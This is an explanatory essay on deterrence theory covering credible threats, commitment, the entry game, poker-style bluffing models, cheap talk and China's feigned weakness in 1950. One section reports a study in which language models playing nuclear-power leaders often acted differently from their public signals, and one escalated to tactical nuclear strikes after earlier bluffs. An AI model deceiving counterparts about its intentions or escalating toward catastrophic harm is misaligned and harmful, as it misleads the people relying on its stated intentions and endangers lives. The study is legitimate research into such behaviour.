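# Credible Threats, Commitment and Bluffing in Deterrence, and Threats to Sabotage a Rival's AI

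## What makes a threat credible, and why are threats doubted?

A coercive threat is an attempt by one party to change what another does by attaching a harmful consequence to it. States threaten war to prevent invasions, firms threaten price cuts to keep competitors out of a market, and unions threaten strikes. The threatener normally hopes never to have to act. Most of the theory dates from the 1950s and 1960s, when American economists and strategists were trying to work out how a country could use weapons that it could not fire without inviting its own destruction. The theory now also applies to AI. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) describes a strategy of "mutually-assured AI malfunction", which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed to keep great powers stable while one of them may be close to superintelligent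 AI.

A threat works only if its target believes it, and the target often has good reason not to. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a March 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) reduced the situation to two choices for each side. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish the victim. Threats have what Ellsberg called "a certain built-in implausibility" because punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off and is sometimes plainly irrational.

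### The vocabulary

Ordinary speech uses "threat" for almost any announcement of harm to come. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), uses the word more narrowly, for a declaration that the speaker will do something he would clearly prefer not to do, depending on how the other party behaves. If the speaker would want to act anyway, Schelling prefers the word "warning". A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, while one who says he will shoot is making a threat. The two can sound exactly alike, and the difference lies in the speaker's incentives, which the trespasser cannot see. It therefore makes some sense to keep the wide use of "threat" and treat the speaker's willingness to act as something the target has to estimate.

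A promise commits the speaker to something the other side welcomes. The speaker has to keep a promise that succeeds but does not have to carry out a threat that succeeds. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, concluded from this that the more certain a threatener is to act if defied, the less likely he is to need to. A threat also contains a promise to spare the target if it complies, because a target that expects to suffer whatever it does has no reason to comply.

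Deterrence means threatening in order to prevent an action. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, introduced the word "compellence" for threats meant to bring an action about or to stop one already under way, because English had no settled word for them. The two differ in who has to move. A driver who parks across a road need do nothing more, and anyone who wants to get past must decide to hit him. A driver who wants the parked car to move must drive at it too fast to stop, and must do so early enough for the other driver to clear the road. Compellence therefore needs a deadline, while deterrence does not. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* fault Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for failing to set one. Stevenson told the Soviets that he would wait for their answer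 until hell froze over, so they could have stalled until their missiles in Cuba were ready.

Compellence is also generally harder than deterrence. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives several reasons. Giving in is visible, and leaders dislike the embarrassment. People tend to fight harder to keep what they have than to change it. Giving in may also leave the target weaker when the next demand comes.

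Threats of either kind can work by punishment, which means hurting the target if it acts, or by denial, which means making the action fail.

A threatener's capability is what it could do. Its resolve is how much it would bear to get its way, and a resolved threatener prefers carrying out its threat to backing down. A threat's credibility is the probability the target gives to the threat being carried out if it defies the threatener. Schelling illustrates the difference between capability and credibility with a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who makes bombs for anarchists. He walks past the London police unharmed, carrying explosives and keeping one hand on the detonator. He explains that being able to kill everyone nearby would not protect him if the police did not believe he would do it.

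### How much belief does a threat need?

Less than one might expect. Suppose that defiance would gain the target an amount *b*, and that punishment, if it came, would cost it *c*. Let *p* be the credibility of the threat. The target that defies gets *b* for certain and loses *c* with probability *p*, so on average it ends up with *b* − *pc*. If it complies, it gets 0. Compliance is better when *pc* is larger than *b*, that is, when

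*p* > *b*/*c*.

With *b* = 10 and *c* = 100, the threshold is 0.1. A target that thinks the threat is 85 percent likely to be empty still expects to lose 15 to gain 10, so it does better not to act. A weakly believed threat can therefore deter if the punishment is large enough. Schwartz and Horowitz accordingly count a threat as effective if the target sees an unacceptably high risk of punishment, even if it doesn't expect to be punished. Schelling explains the Western response to the Hungarian uprising of 1956 in this way. On his account, Western governments thought the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to react, that Hungary was not worth the risk, even though they did not think the Soviets would come out of a war better than the West.

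The formula makes the simplifying assumptions that the target keeps its gain even when punished, cares about average outcomes and not about risk itself, and suffers nothing if it complies. The last assumption matters most. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, measures the deterrent value of a threat by the probability of punishment after a provocation minus the probability of punishment without one, so *p* alone determines this value only when the second probability is zero.

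A threat of denial, unlike a threat of punishment, cannot make up for being doubted by being more severe. Suppose the target must spend 2 on an attempt, whether or not it works, and success would be worth 10. The target gives up only if it puts the chance of failure above 0.8, because the most it can lose is the 2 it spends. The defender's anger or firepower does not change that threshold. But a threat of denial has the advantage that a defender usually wants to stop an attack in progress, so the target has less reason to doubt the defender's will and can concentrate on whether the defender has the means.

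Making *c* enormous does not remove every doubt, because a larger threat can be harder to believe. Schelling argues that a threat large enough to succeed never has to be carried out, so in principle no threat is too large, and nuclear destruction as the penalty for a misdemeanor would be merely superfluous. He makes an exception for threats whose size makes them hard to believe, and that exception covers many cases. Raising the punishment in the example from 100 to 1,000 lowers the threshold to 0.01. But if the target believed the smaller threat with probability 0.2 and believes the larger one with probability 0.005, its expected loss falls from 20 to 5, which is no longer enough to deter it.

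### The entry game

A target may set *p* near zero even when the threatener plainly has the means to hurt it. *The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) gives the standard demonstration. It imagines a chain with branches in twenty towns and a possible local competitor in each. One town is enough to show the difficulty, though a chain with nineteen others to defend may also care about its reputation. The competitor moves first and either stays out or enters the market. If it enters, the chain either fights a ruinous price war or accommodates the newcomer and shares the market.

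| What happens | Competitor gets | Chain gets |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Competitor enters, chain accommodates | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, chain fights | 0 | 0 |

The chain wants the competitor to stay out, so it threatens to fight if the competitor enters. Whether the competitor should believe this can be worked out by backward induction, which means reasoning from the end of the game to the beginning. Once the competitor has entered, the chain gets 0 from fighting and 2 from accommodating, so it accommodates. The competitor can predict this, and it enters because it will get 2 by entering and only 1 by staying out. Both end up with 2, and the threat has made no difference.

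The empty threat can still be part of a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Suppose the competitor stays out and the chain plans to fight any entry. The competitor cannot gain by switching, since entering against a chain that fights would bring 0 instead of 1. The chain cannot gain either, because it collects 5 under any plan if the competitor stays out. This pair of strategies is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but only because the chain never has to carry out its threat. The textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* attributes this result to an assumption in models that list only whole strategies, which is that each player chooses a plan once and for all and cannot revise it as events unfold.

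Selten's remedy was to require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies are in equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. A subgame is the part of a game that begins at some decision and includes everything that can follow it. Every planned move must therefore still be the player's best choice if the moment for it comes. The chain's threat to fight if the competitor enters fails this test, because after entry the chain gets 2 from accommodating and 0 from fighting. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is entry followed by accommodation. According to Kamiński (2017), Schelling's notion of an incredible threat was intuitive but hard to formalize, and Selten's 1965 concept of subgame perfection ruled out equilibria that rest on such threats, along with other unreasonable equilibria that had nothing to do with threats.

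The chain is able to fight, but the competitor rightly doubts that it would, because after entry fighting would bring the chain 0 and accommodating would bring 2. If the competitor believed the threat, the chain would get 5 instead of 2, a gain of 3. The chain could make the threat credible by making accommodation worse for itself. Suppose it deposited 3 with a third party and would forfeit the deposit if it ever accommodated an entrant. Accommodating would then bring 2 − 3 = −1, while fighting would still bring 0, so the chain would fight. Seeing this, the competitor would stay out, and the chain would collect its 5 and keep the deposit.

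This is the commitment problem. A party would gain by binding itself now to an act it will not want to perform when the time comes, but it cannot get that gain without some means of binding itself. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Roger Myerson quotes a passage in which Selten and John Harsanyi credit Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on the ability to make firm commitments.

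The earlier formula also applies to the entry game. Entering gains the competitor 1 over staying out if the chain accommodates, and a price war would cost it 2. The threshold *b*/*c* is therefore one half, so the competitor would stay out if it thought the chain more likely than not to fight. By backward induction, it should put that probability at zero.

That conclusion depends on the payoffs including everything the players care about. *Credible Threats* (2025) gives a game in which the first player can share, which gives it 7 and the second player 13, or grab. After a grab, the second player can accept 3, which leaves the first with 17, or punish, which leaves both with nothing. By the usual reasoning, the second player accepts because 3 is more than 0, so the first player grabs. But a second player who had counted on 13 will be frustrated that 3 is now the most it can get, and may prefer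 that both get nothing. If the first player foresees this, and the second expects the first to foresee it, the threat to punish becomes credible without a deposit or any other device. The objection is fair, but it doesn't refute Selten's logic, because a person who would rather punish than accept has different payoffs from those in the table. A government deciding whether to go to war also may not react as a cheated individual would.

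### Retaliation on behalf of an ally

Now suppose the competitor is a state considering an attack on another state's ally, and the price war is nuclear retaliation. Once the attack has happened, the threat to retaliate no longer has a purpose and, as Schelling puts it for threats in general, "its deterrence value is zero". Striking the attacker's cities would not bring the ally back, and an attacker whose nuclear forces survived could strike the protector's cities in return. Schwartz and Horowitz call the actual use of nuclear weapons against such an opponent irrational. By backward induction, the protector will not retaliate, and the attacker knows this and attacks.

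Schelling observes that nobody seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether the United States would fire missiles to defend France. His rough rule is that a country's threat to defend its homeland is believable even when unspoken, but it has to make its threats to fight for anywhere else believable.

Backward induction puts *p* at zero, but under the formula deterrence requires only that *p* exceed *b*/*c*, and when *c* is the loss of the attacker's own cities, a probability of a few percent may be enough. The proof that retaliation is not credible also depends on strong premises. The attacker must be sure of the protector's payoffs, the protector must have nothing at stake beyond the lost ally, and nothing must happen by accident or impulse. A small failure of any of these could raise *p* above the threshold. A promise to defend an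 ally with nuclear weapons may therefore still deter, but its force must come from something other than the claim that retaliation would be sensible at the time. Retaliation is also a special case because it is purely punishment, whereas troops stationed on the ally's soil may still be able to slow or stop an invasion after it has begun.

### Grounds for doubt

A target may doubt a threat for several reasons, and it matters which, because they do not all have the same cure.

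The entry game isolates one reason to doubt a threat, which is that the threatener, once defied, might lose more by carrying it out than by letting the matter go. The target's losses don't enter into this comparison. Schelling rejects the common view that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener. A driver with a new car can threaten to ram an old one, and people sue at great expense over small damages.

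Threats are also doubted when the state making them has weak interests in the dispute. A state may be able to endure a war and still think that the thing in dispute doesn't justify one. "Many territories are just not worth a war," Schelling writes, and a loosely worded commitment makes it easy for a government with weak interests to back out. West Berlin had clear boundaries and Western soldiers stationed inside them, and the Soviets left it alone. The Western commitment to the city as a whole was vaguer, so when the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, Western governments could interpret it as not requiring force, and they did. Schelling thinks the Soviets had probably expected this lenient interpretation.

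A threat may also be doubted because the threatener seems unable to carry it out. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling remarks that Khrushchev may not have had any such rockets. A threatener can also have weapons but be unable to use them effectively, and Myerson treats the ability to use them as a separate question from the willingness to do so.

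Divided authority is a less obvious reason to doubt a threat. Schelling imagines twenty men held up by a single robber with a gun and six bullets. They can overpower him if they are prepared to lose six men, and they may well want to. But if the robber announces that he will shoot whoever moves first, and the men have no way of sharing the risk, they cannot make a persuasive threat to rush him. Alliances can find themselves in a similar position, and so can single governments. Myerson points out that elected leaders answer to voters, and that a costly act of retaliation helps those voters only indirectly, by influencing what adversaries do later. A target that doubts whether the voters see this benefit will doubt the leader's threat as well. Division can strengthen a position, however, when it obstructs retreat rather than action. Schelling argues that a negotiator gains bargaining strength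 when his legislature has restricted him so that he cannot give way even if he wants to.

A state may also hesitate to carry out a threat because it fears counter-retaliation, which, unlike other drawbacks, depends on a further choice by the target. A protector that strikes back on behalf of an ally suffers the worst consequences only if the attacker then strikes in turn, and that second strike may be as pointless for the attacker as the first was for the protector. Each side's decision therefore depends on what it expects the other to do next, and this reasoning has no obvious stopping point. In practice, the risk alone makes many scholars skeptical of any nuclear threat that goes beyond self-defense. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who used statistics and case studies and found little evidence that nuclear weapons help states coerce others. Nuclear threats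 can also be doubted when the target has no nuclear weapons, because the political and economic penalties for using them would still be severe.

### What information can and cannot fix

Schelling argued in a 1956 essay that a threat fails unless the threatener can "rearrange or display his own incentives" to show that he would have reason to act. This distinction helps sort the doubts into those that can be answered by giving the other side information about existing incentives and those that require changing the incentives themselves.

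A state can best answer doubts about its capability by demonstrating it. It is easier to prove something true than something false, and a state that has the weapons can test them in public or use them in a small conflict, as Myerson suggests. Information can also correct a target that overestimates how much carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener, underestimates the threatener's interest in the dispute, or thinks a president needs consent that the law does not require.

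When a target is right to doubt a threat, more information only confirms the doubt. The entry game assumes that both players know all the payoffs, and the competitor enters because it knows them. If retaliation would hurt the protector more than it could help, or if voters would not tolerate it, then fully disclosing the protector's situation would destroy the threat. The protector must then either change its incentives or hope that the target stays misinformed. Likewise, publishing an accurate estimate of the damage from counter-retaliation does not reduce that damage.

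Some doubts fall outside this division because there is not yet any fact to show the target. Schelling thinks nobody could have said confidently in May 1950 whether the United States would fight for South Korea. The answer depended on how things looked when the invasion came, who was advising the president, and what else was happening in the world. He concludes that a commitment is often more a prediction than a policy, and a government may be no better than its adversaries at predicting what it will do. A target that gives such a government a middling chance of fighting has not made an error that anyone could correct.

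A target may doubt a threat even when the threatener would carry it out and knows that it would. The target would believe the threat if it could see the threatener's resolve, but it can't, and a threatener with no resolve would describe itself in the same words.

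## How is bluffing modeled?

A bluff is a threat that the threatener would not carry out if defied. Bluffers gain by sounding resolved, so a target may think a real threat is empty and test it. Game theorists first worked out this bluff problem for poker, where a player can bet on a bad hand as if it were good, and where the rules are simple enough to calculate how often a player should bluff.

### Poker

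*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the founding book of game theory, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, has a chapter on poker. A simpler game than theirs yields the main result. The pot already holds an amount *P*. One player, the bettor, knows whether their hand is sure to win or sure to lose. The other player, the caller, has a middling hand. The bettor can check, in which case the higher hand takes the pot, or bet an amount *B*. After a bet, the caller can either fold and give up the pot or call by also putting in *B*, and then the two compare hands.

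The bettor always bets a winning hand, so the only puzzle is how often to bet a losing one. Let *q* be the share of bets that are bluffs. Calling wins *P* + *B* from a bluff and loses *B* to a real hand, so on average it brings

*q*(*P* + *B*) − (1 − *q*)*B*,

while folding brings 0. If calling does better than folding, the caller calls every bet, and then every bluff loses money. If calling does worse, the caller folds every time, and the bettor should bluff more. Play settles only where the expression equals zero, which gives

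*q* = *B*/(*P* + 2*B*).

The calling rate *c* follows in the same way. A bluff wins *P* when the caller folds and loses *B* when the caller calls, and checking a losing hand brings 0. The bettor will bluff some of the time but not all of it only if (1 − *c*)*P* = *cB*, so

*c* = *P*/(*P* + *B*).

With a pot of 2 and a bet of 2, a third of all bets are bluffs, and the caller calls half of all bets. Each player's rate depends on the other's payoffs. The bettor bluffs just often enough that calling and folding are equally good for the caller, and the caller calls just often enough that bluffing and not bluffing are equally good for the bettor.

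Suppose that half the bettor's hands are winners. If the bettor never bluffs, the caller will soon learn to fold every time, and the bettor will take the pot of 2 with half the hands, for an average of 1. If the bettor bets every hand, the caller will always call, and the bettor will win 4 with half the hands and lose 2 with the rest, which also averages 1. But if the bettor bluffs with half of the losing hands, so that one bet in three is a bluff, the average is 1.5 whatever the caller does. The bluffs themselves earn nothing on average, and the extra 0.5 comes from the winning hands, because the caller now sometimes calls them.

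Von Neumann's own version allows more hand strengths. As *von Neumann and Newman Pokers with Finite Decks* (2024) presents it, both players put in 1 and each receives a random number between 0 and 1 as a hand. With a bet of 2, the first player should bet the top two ninths of hands and the bottom ninth, and check the rest, so a third of the bets are again bluffs. The weakest hands make the best bluffs because they would win almost nothing by checking. The second player should call with the top four ninths, which is half of the hands that beat the strongest bluffing hand. With these strategies, the first player gains a ninth of a unit per round on average.

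Harold Kuhn devised the smallest game of this sort in 1950, using three cards numbered 1 to 3. Under the rules in *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021), each player receives one card, the pot starts at $2 and a bet is $1. For these amounts, the formulas give a bluffing share of a quarter and a calling rate of two thirds, and both figures hold when the first player bets. That player bets the 3 three times as often as the 1. The second player always calls with the 3, never with the 1, and one time in three with the 2. A bluffer holding the 1 is equally likely to face the 2 or the 3, so the second player calls the bluff two thirds of the time.

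### A deterrence game

The method also applies to threats. Suppose a threatener wants to keep a target from seizing something. The threatener is resolved with probability 0.2, which means it will fight if challenged. Otherwise it is unresolved and will back down. The threatener knows its own type, while the target knows only the probabilities. The threatener first makes a threat or stays silent. After a threat, the target challenges or yields.

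| What happens | Target gets | Unresolved threatener gets |
|---|---|---|
| No threat, target takes the prize | 1 | 0 |
| Threat, target yields | 0 | 2 |
| Threat, target challenges a bluffer | 1 | −1 |
| Threat, target challenges a resolved threatener | −3 | (does not arise) |

A resolved threatener always makes the threat, since it would rather fight than give way and the threat may save it from having to fight. If unresolved threateners never bluffed, every threat would be real and the target would always yield, so an unresolved threatener could gain 2 by bluffing. If they always bluffed, only a fifth of threats would be real. Challenging would then gain the target 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so it would challenge every time, and the bluffers would do better to stay silent.

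The equilibrium lies between. Let *m* be the share of threats that are real, which is also their credibility. A challenge brings the target (1 − *m*) − 3*m* on average, and this equals zero when *m* is one quarter. (The threshold *b*/*c* for a threat to deter gives the same answer. The prize is worth 1, and a war that turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 3 costs 4.) If a fraction *x* of unresolved threateners bluff, then

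*m* = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8*x*),

which equals one quarter when *x* = 0.75. So three quarters of unresolved threateners bluff. For them to be willing either to bluff or to stay silent, the target must challenge at a rate *y* that makes 2(1 − *y*) − *y* equal to zero, and that rate is two thirds. War comes when the target challenges a resolved threatener, with probability 0.2 × 2/3, or about 13 percent.

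In 300 such crises, 60 threateners are resolved and 240 are not. Of the unresolved, 60 stay silent and 180 bluff. The target therefore faces 240 threats, 180 of them bluffs and 60 genuine. It yields to 80, of which 60 are bluffs. It challenges the other 160, exposing 120 bluffers and starting 40 wars. The target would have yielded in all 40 had it known the threatener was resolved.

John Harsanyi proposed an interpretation of mixed strategies that fits the fact that governments don't decide at random whether to bluff. Governments differ in small ways that outsiders can't see, such as a leader's temperament, and these differences lead some governments that wouldn't carry out a threat to bluff and others to stay silent. To the target, the effect is the same as if each had chosen at random.

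The results change with the prior, meaning the probability that the target gives to facing a resolved threatener before it hears any threat.

| Prior | Unresolved threateners that bluff | Threats that are real | Threats that the target challenges | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 25% | 67% | 3% |
| 10% | 33% | 25% | 67% | 7% |
| 20% | 75% | 25% | 67% | 13% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

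As long as the prior probability that a threatener is resolved is below 0.25, raising it doesn't make threats more credible, because unresolved threateners bluff more often and keep the share of real threats at one quarter. The chance of war, however, rises with the prior, to almost 17 percent. Above 0.25, enough threats are real that the target does better to yield than to challenge, even if every unresolved threatener bluffs. With a prior of 0.3, the target knows that 70 percent of threats are bluffs, and it yields to all of them. The shift at 0.25 is this abrupt only because the model has a single kind of target. If targets valued the prize differently, some would stop challenging at a lower prior than others.

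A larger penalty for a failed bluff can reduce the chance of war without reducing bluffing. If the bluffer's loss rises from 1 to 4, perhaps because voters punish leaders who back down, the target challenges one third of threats instead of two thirds, and the chance of war halves. Unresolved threateners bluff just as often as before, because their bluffing rate depends on the target's payoffs, which have not changed. Counting bluffs would therefore miss the penalty's effect.

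Economists name such equilibria after how much the threatener's behavior reveals about its type:

- In a pooling equilibrium all types do the same thing, so the target learns nothing. This happens with a prior of 0.3, when everyone threatens.
- In a separating equilibrium each type does something different, so the target learns which it faces.
- In a semi-separating equilibrium some types mix, and the target learns a little. With a prior of 0.2, silence proves that the threatener is unresolved, while a threat raises the chance that it is resolved from 20 to 25 percent.

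Separation requires something that stops unresolved threateners from making threats even though the target would believe them. For example, if a threatener first had to spend 3 to mobilize an army, an unresolved one would make no threat, because a successful bluff would gain it only 2. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a richer model, in which some challengers would attack even a defender they knew to be resolved. As the largest penalty that a defender can attach to its own retreat shrinks, the equilibrium goes from separating to semi-separating to pooling. Once bluffing is possible, war is more likely than under separation, because challengers who would not attack a defender they knew to be resolved now attack in the hope that the defender is bluffing.

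### Why words alone fail

In the worked game, an unresolved threatener loses 1 if it bluffs and is challenged, and nothing if it stays silent, so its threats are not quite mere words. If a challenged bluffer also lost nothing, an unresolved threatener would have no reason to stay silent as long as the target might yield. All of them would threaten, only a fifth of threats would be real, and the target would challenge every one. War would follow in 20 percent of cases, the same as if nobody could speak.

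Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this difficulty central to explaining why wars happen. War is costly, so there should usually be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that leaders who misjudge each other's strength or resolve can't correct the mistake just by talking, because each has private information about their own capabilities and willingness to fight, and an incentive to misrepresent it to get a better deal. They may therefore be unable to make their resolve clear without running a real risk of war. The 40 wars in the 300 crises are of this kind, and they happen even though nobody in them is irrational or has miscalculated the odds.

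*Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (Liu 2021) considers the extreme case of a mediator powerful enough to rule out war. Each leader privately tells the mediator how well their state would do in a war. Because the mediator will prevent war whatever they report, leaders risk nothing by exaggerating. Leaders of every type therefore send whichever message brings the best deal, so the messages reveal nothing about their strength or resolve. Liu finds that this holds even when leaders would be punished at home for backing down.

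Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it, it binds nobody and it cannot be checked. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in a 1982 paper, *Strategic Information Transmission*, that cheap talk can carry some information when the speaker's and listener's interests partly agree, and can carry more when those interests are closer.

Suppose a field commander knows how many reinforcements a front needs, but headquarters knows only that the number is between 0 and 100,000, with every number equally likely. Headquarters wants to send what the front needs, and the commander always wants 10,000 more than that. Headquarters can't trust precise figures, because the commander would inflate them if it did. But it can trust a vague report. The commander could say "few" when the need is below 30,000 and "many" when it is above, and headquarters could send the average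 for each range, 15,000 or 65,000. A commander who needs 30,000 would like 40,000, which is equally far from both. If the need is lower, the commander prefers 15,000, and if it is higher, 65,000, so the commander tells the truth in either case. If the commander always wanted at least 25,000 more than the front needs, no such dividing line would exist and headquarters should ignore the reports.

The commander's words are informative because commanders with different needs want different responses. In the deterrence game, a threatener who is bluffing and one who is not both want the target to yield, so the target can't tell them apart by what they say. Talk can be informative in deterrence too, when threateners want different responses. For example, a state might be willing to fight for only one of two islands, while its rival wants either island but has only enough ships to take one. The state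 has no reason to name the wrong island, because the rival would then seize the one it cares about, so the rival can believe it. A government may also tell the truth today so that others believe it later, but then lying has a consequence for it, the loss of credibility.

### Feigning weakness

Unlike the strong actors discussed so far, who wanted to look strong, China hid its strength in October and November 1950. United Nations forces under American command were advancing through North Korea, and China wanted them to stop. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, describes how little China did to back up its warnings. It issued propaganda, sent somewhat contradictory messages through a diplomatic channel it knew the Americans distrusted, and moved a few "volunteers" across the border. Meanwhile its army marched into Korea in secret, under orders to hide every man and animal by day. In late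 November the American command estimated that it faced at most about 70,000 Chinese troops. There were more than 300,000, and they defeated the offensive that General Douglas MacArthur launched on November 24.

China's secrecy looks like a blunder in the deterrence game, because a resolved state hid its resolve when it could have shown it. Schelling found the decision hard to explain, since a conspicuous early entry might have persuaded the UN command to stop. Surprise helped China once the fighting began, but that explains the secrecy only if China preferred fighting to deterring. Slantchev thinks this highly doubtful, though some historians hold that China was eager to fight.

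Slantchev's explanation is that a strong state wants its rival to think it strong during the bargaining but weak if war comes. In his model, a challenger demands a share of a prize. Its rival accepts or refuses, and if it refuses, it decides whether to mobilize extra forces before the war. Suppose a strong challenger would win with probability 0.8 if the rival does not mobilize and 0.5 if it does, and a weak challenger with probability 0.3 and 0.2 respectively. Mobilizing costs the rival 0.2 of the value of the prize. It raises the rival's chance of winning by 0.3 against a strong challenger, which is worth the cost, but by only 0.1 against a weak one, which isn't. The rival therefore mobilizes only if it thinks the challenger is at least as likely to be strong as weak.

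A strong challenger that makes a bold demand reveals its strength, and if the rival refuses, the challenger fights with a 0.5 chance of winning. If it instead makes the modest demand that a weak challenger would make, it gets less from a settlement but may fight with a 0.8 chance of winning. When war is likely enough, the modest demand can be better, and in equilibrium strong challengers sometimes make it. The absence of a signal is therefore weaker evidence of weakness than American officials supposed in 1950. This also worsens the problem of uncertainty, because the only party with a reason to reduce it may choose not to.

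A similar move in poker is slow-playing, or trapping, where a player checks a strong hand to draw a bet from a weaker one. Both slow-playing and bluffing appear in the equilibria of three-player Kuhn poker, according to *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025). But the slow-player wants the opponent to bet, while China, on Slantchev's reading, would have preferred the Americans to stop.

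### How people bluff

The formulas describe optimal play, and experiments testing whether real people come close to it have had mixed results. Rapoport and colleagues (1997), in *Randomization and Adaptive Learning in a Simplified Poker Game*, had thirty pairs of subjects play three poker games in which one player had information the other lacked. The informed players bluffed less often than they should have, and the uninformed players called too often. Neither the individuals nor the group as a whole matched the equilibrium. A simple model in which players gradually learn to repeat choices that have worked fit the general trends better.

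Van Essen and Wooders (2013), in *Blind Stealing*, found that people bluffed more than they would in equilibrium. They recruited 34 students who played poker online and 42 who did not, and had each play up to 200 hands against one opponent from the same group. The deck held one ace and three kings. The first player bet or folded, the second called or folded, and two kings split the pot. In equilibrium, a first player with a king bluffs half the time, and a second player with a king calls three quarters of the time.

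| | Bluffed with a king | Called with a king |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Poker players | 65.6% | 74.3% |
| Other students | 69.0% | 78.5% |

The inexperienced students bluffed 72.5 percent of the time in the first hundred hands and 65.3 percent in the second, when they were indistinguishable on average from the poker players. But individual play varied. Three students bet every king, which an alert opponent could have exploited by always calling. Even among the poker players, about half bluffed at rates too far from 50 percent to be explained by chance in the first hundred hands.

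The two experiments disagree on whether people bluff too much or too little, perhaps partly because their rules and wording differed. In Van Essen and Wooders's game, a player who did not bet had to fold and immediately lose the hand, which may have made bluffing more tempting. They also used familiar poker terms, while Rapoport and colleagues mostly used abstract ones. In both experiments, inexperienced players called too often. If governments did the same, they would test real threats more often than the theory predicts. But we can't infer much about governments from these results, because a student who calls wrongly loses a few chips, while a government risks a war.

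### How language models bluff

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) reintroduced stakes, though only simulated ones, by having three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then publicly signaled what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both came from a ladder of 30 options running from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but Payne gave each option a number from −95 to 1,000 and counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points.

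| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |

Actions that fell short of what was signaled are the closest thing here to bluffs, but Claude more often did more than it had signaled. Payne reports that Claude did what it had signaled in 84 percent of its low-level actions, but exceeded its signal in 70 percent of those in the middle of the escalation ladder and 60 percent of those at the top. He interprets this as a strategy of building trust when the stakes were low and then exploiting it. He may be right, but these figures group turns by the action taken, so a signal of severe action followed by a mild act counts as a low-level turn. Bluffs would therefore look rare at the top of the ladder whatever Claude's strategy was.

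The models also made 285 explicit conditional threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 percent. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude made 34. Their success rates were almost the same, although GPT-5.2 followed through much less reliably. Payne concludes that threats failed more often than they worked. But the other 73 percent includes cases where the opponent carried on as before, and the figure does not measure how often opponents would have de-escalated without a threat. The scoring also rewarded escalation by giving territory to whichever side acted more aggressively. No model in any game chose one of the eight options for making concessions.

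One game shows how a record of bluffs can hide a real intention. GPT-5.2 had signaled a nuclear threat and then carried out only conventional operations. On the next turn, Gemini noted GPT-5.2's pattern of "say-do" gaps and predicted another conventional move. GPT-5.2 instead signaled and chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which the simulation's random accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini could not have heeded that last signal, because both sides moved at once and each saw the other's signal only on the following turn. In the deterrence game, by contrast, the target hears the threat before it decides. Payne warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and developers have since replaced all three models.

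### Where poker misleads

Poker players compete for a fixed pot, so a player with a winning hand wants the other to call, and welcomes a reputation for bluffing because it brings calls. But both sides lose something in a war, so a threatener that is willing to carry out its threat usually wants the target to yield. Bluffers harm this kind of threatener because they are the reason the target doubts it.

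Both sides in the deterrence game know that the prior is 0.2 and know that the other knows it, just as poker players know the stakes and the deck. The results depend heavily on this shared knowledge. Suppose the prior is 0.2 but unresolved threateners wrongly believe that the target puts it at 0.3. They will all bluff, expecting the target to yield. The target, expecting them all to bluff, will challenge every threat, and the chance of war rises from 13 to 20 percent. Unlike a poker pot, the stakes of a war are not fixed. In Slantchev's model, the odds of victory depend on what the rival believes, because a rival that expects a strong enemy prepares for one.

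Finally, a call in poker reveals whether the bettor was bluffing, because the players turn over their cards. If the other player folds, the bettor need not show anything, and in Van Essen and Wooders's experiment players saw the opponent's card only after a call. A target that yields to a threat also doesn't learn whether it was a bluff. But a target that challenges the threat may not learn this either. A government that backs down may have been bluffing all along, or may have meant its threat and changed its mind when challenged. Even a war can leave a government's original intentions unclear. China fought in Korea, and historians still disagree about whether it had wanted to deter the Americans or to fight them.

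## What can a state do to show that it is not bluffing?

If a state cannot prove with words that its threat is real, it has to do something that a bluffer would be unwilling to do. Economists call this a costly signal. Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973 with the example of a degree. An employer can take a degree as evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less capable people would have found it too hard to earn.

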